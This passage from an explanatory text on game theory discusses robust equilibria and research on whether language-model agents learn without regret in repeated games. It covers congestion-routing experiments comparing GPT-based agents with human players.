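The first row is the Bayesian equilibrium and the second is the symmetric robust equilibrium. Agents that do without the probabilities lose 0.2 points here, a small loss if they have no reliable probabilities anyway.

Full caution lowers payoffs more and perversely makes urgent jobs go early less often than flexible ones. An urgent agent that goes early 20% of the time averages 0.8 whatever the other agent does, because it gets 0.8 × 1 if the other goes early and 0.2 × 4 if the other goes late. That guarantee would be useful to A if B were trying to hurt it, but B isn't.

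The fixed order is also a robust-optimisation equilibrium because, whatever the jobs are, neither agent gains by departing from it. If A and B are both cautious, they therefore have several equilibria, with values from 2.6 to 5, and no way to choose between them.

### Whether language models learn without regret

Language models could benefit from Roughgarden's result without running a special algorithm if their regret fades as they play. Park, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, tested whether it does in GPT-4 and other models of its generation. In repeated games, the models never saw the payoff table. After each round, they saw only how well each of their own actions would have done.

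A learner is called no-regret if its total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Over 25 rounds, GPT-4's total regret grew roughly as the number of rounds to the power 0.63 in two-player games, 0.69 with three players and 0.80 with four. At 0.63, doubling the number of rounds raises total regret by about 55%. GPT-4 often had less regret than two standard no-regret algorithms.

But a no-regret algorithm has to work against every opponent, and GPT-4 did not always do so. When the environment always penalised whichever of two actions the model had favoured, GPT-4's total regret grew at least as fast as the number of rounds. It failed in a similar way when the better action alternated between the two, with some noise. Park and colleagues then trained small models directly to minimise regret, and these did well in both tests. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention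 Model* (2026) develops the theory of such training, including for swap regret, a stricter kind of regret that leads to correlated equilibrium when minimised.

The format of agents' history also affects their choices. Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, had 18 GPT-4o agents choose between two equally good routes for 40 rounds. In equilibrium, half of the agents take each route. Only about 15% took the emptier route when they got a full transcript of past rounds, compared with about 40% when they got a short summary. Summaries also cut regret to between a fifth and a quarter of its level with full transcripts. More information about others made play less stable, as agents that saw everyone's past choices changed routes more often than agents that saw only their own.

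Goodyear and colleagues then added a third route that is attractive to each agent but raises everyone's equilibrium cost from 300 to 360. When agents got summaries of their own choices and regrets, an average of 17.7 out of 18 took it, compared with 14.8 in an earlier experiment with people. Lower regret brought the agents closer to equilibrium, which in this game left them all worse off.

Newer models can still have very high regret. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) had 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini choose between two identical roads every day. Each road took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of agents using it, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. Each agent saw its own record of the last five days, and most groups also got a daily message.

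| Daily message | Average travel time |
|---|---|
| None | 96 min |
| Yesterday's times on both roads | 71 min |
| The name of yesterday's emptier road | 64 min |
| The same, with a warning that others may switch to it | 95 min |
| (For comparison: each agent tosses a coin) | 60.8 min |

Without a message, nearly every agent changed roads every day, so the crowd moved back and forth. An agent that stayed on one road would have averaged about 60 minutes. With the warning, about 96% of the agents stayed on the same crowded road, each expecting the others to leave it. An agent that moved alone would have cut its time from 95 minutes to 26, but hardly any did, even after 100 days.

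The instructions may have encouraged this, since they told every agent to consider how others might react. The result also varied by model. When GPT-5.4 mini was allowed to reason before answering, its time with the warning fell to 70–75 minutes. The warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. But GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, got stuck on one road at its default reasoning setting even without the warning, and averaged 92 minutes.

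Simple learning rules aren't always safer. Ezaki and colleagues also simulated agents that favoured whichever road had recently been faster. The agents split almost evenly between the two roads when each knew only its own travel times, but swung back and forth when they all saw the times for both. Regret matching guards against such swings by making each agent likely to keep its current choice.

Groups of 20 people averaged 62 minutes, about the same as if they had chosen roads by coin toss. Some habitually took the recommended road and others avoided it, which may have helped keep the roads balanced. When 5 people shared the roads with 15 agents under the warning, the people learned to take the road the agents avoided. The people averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80.
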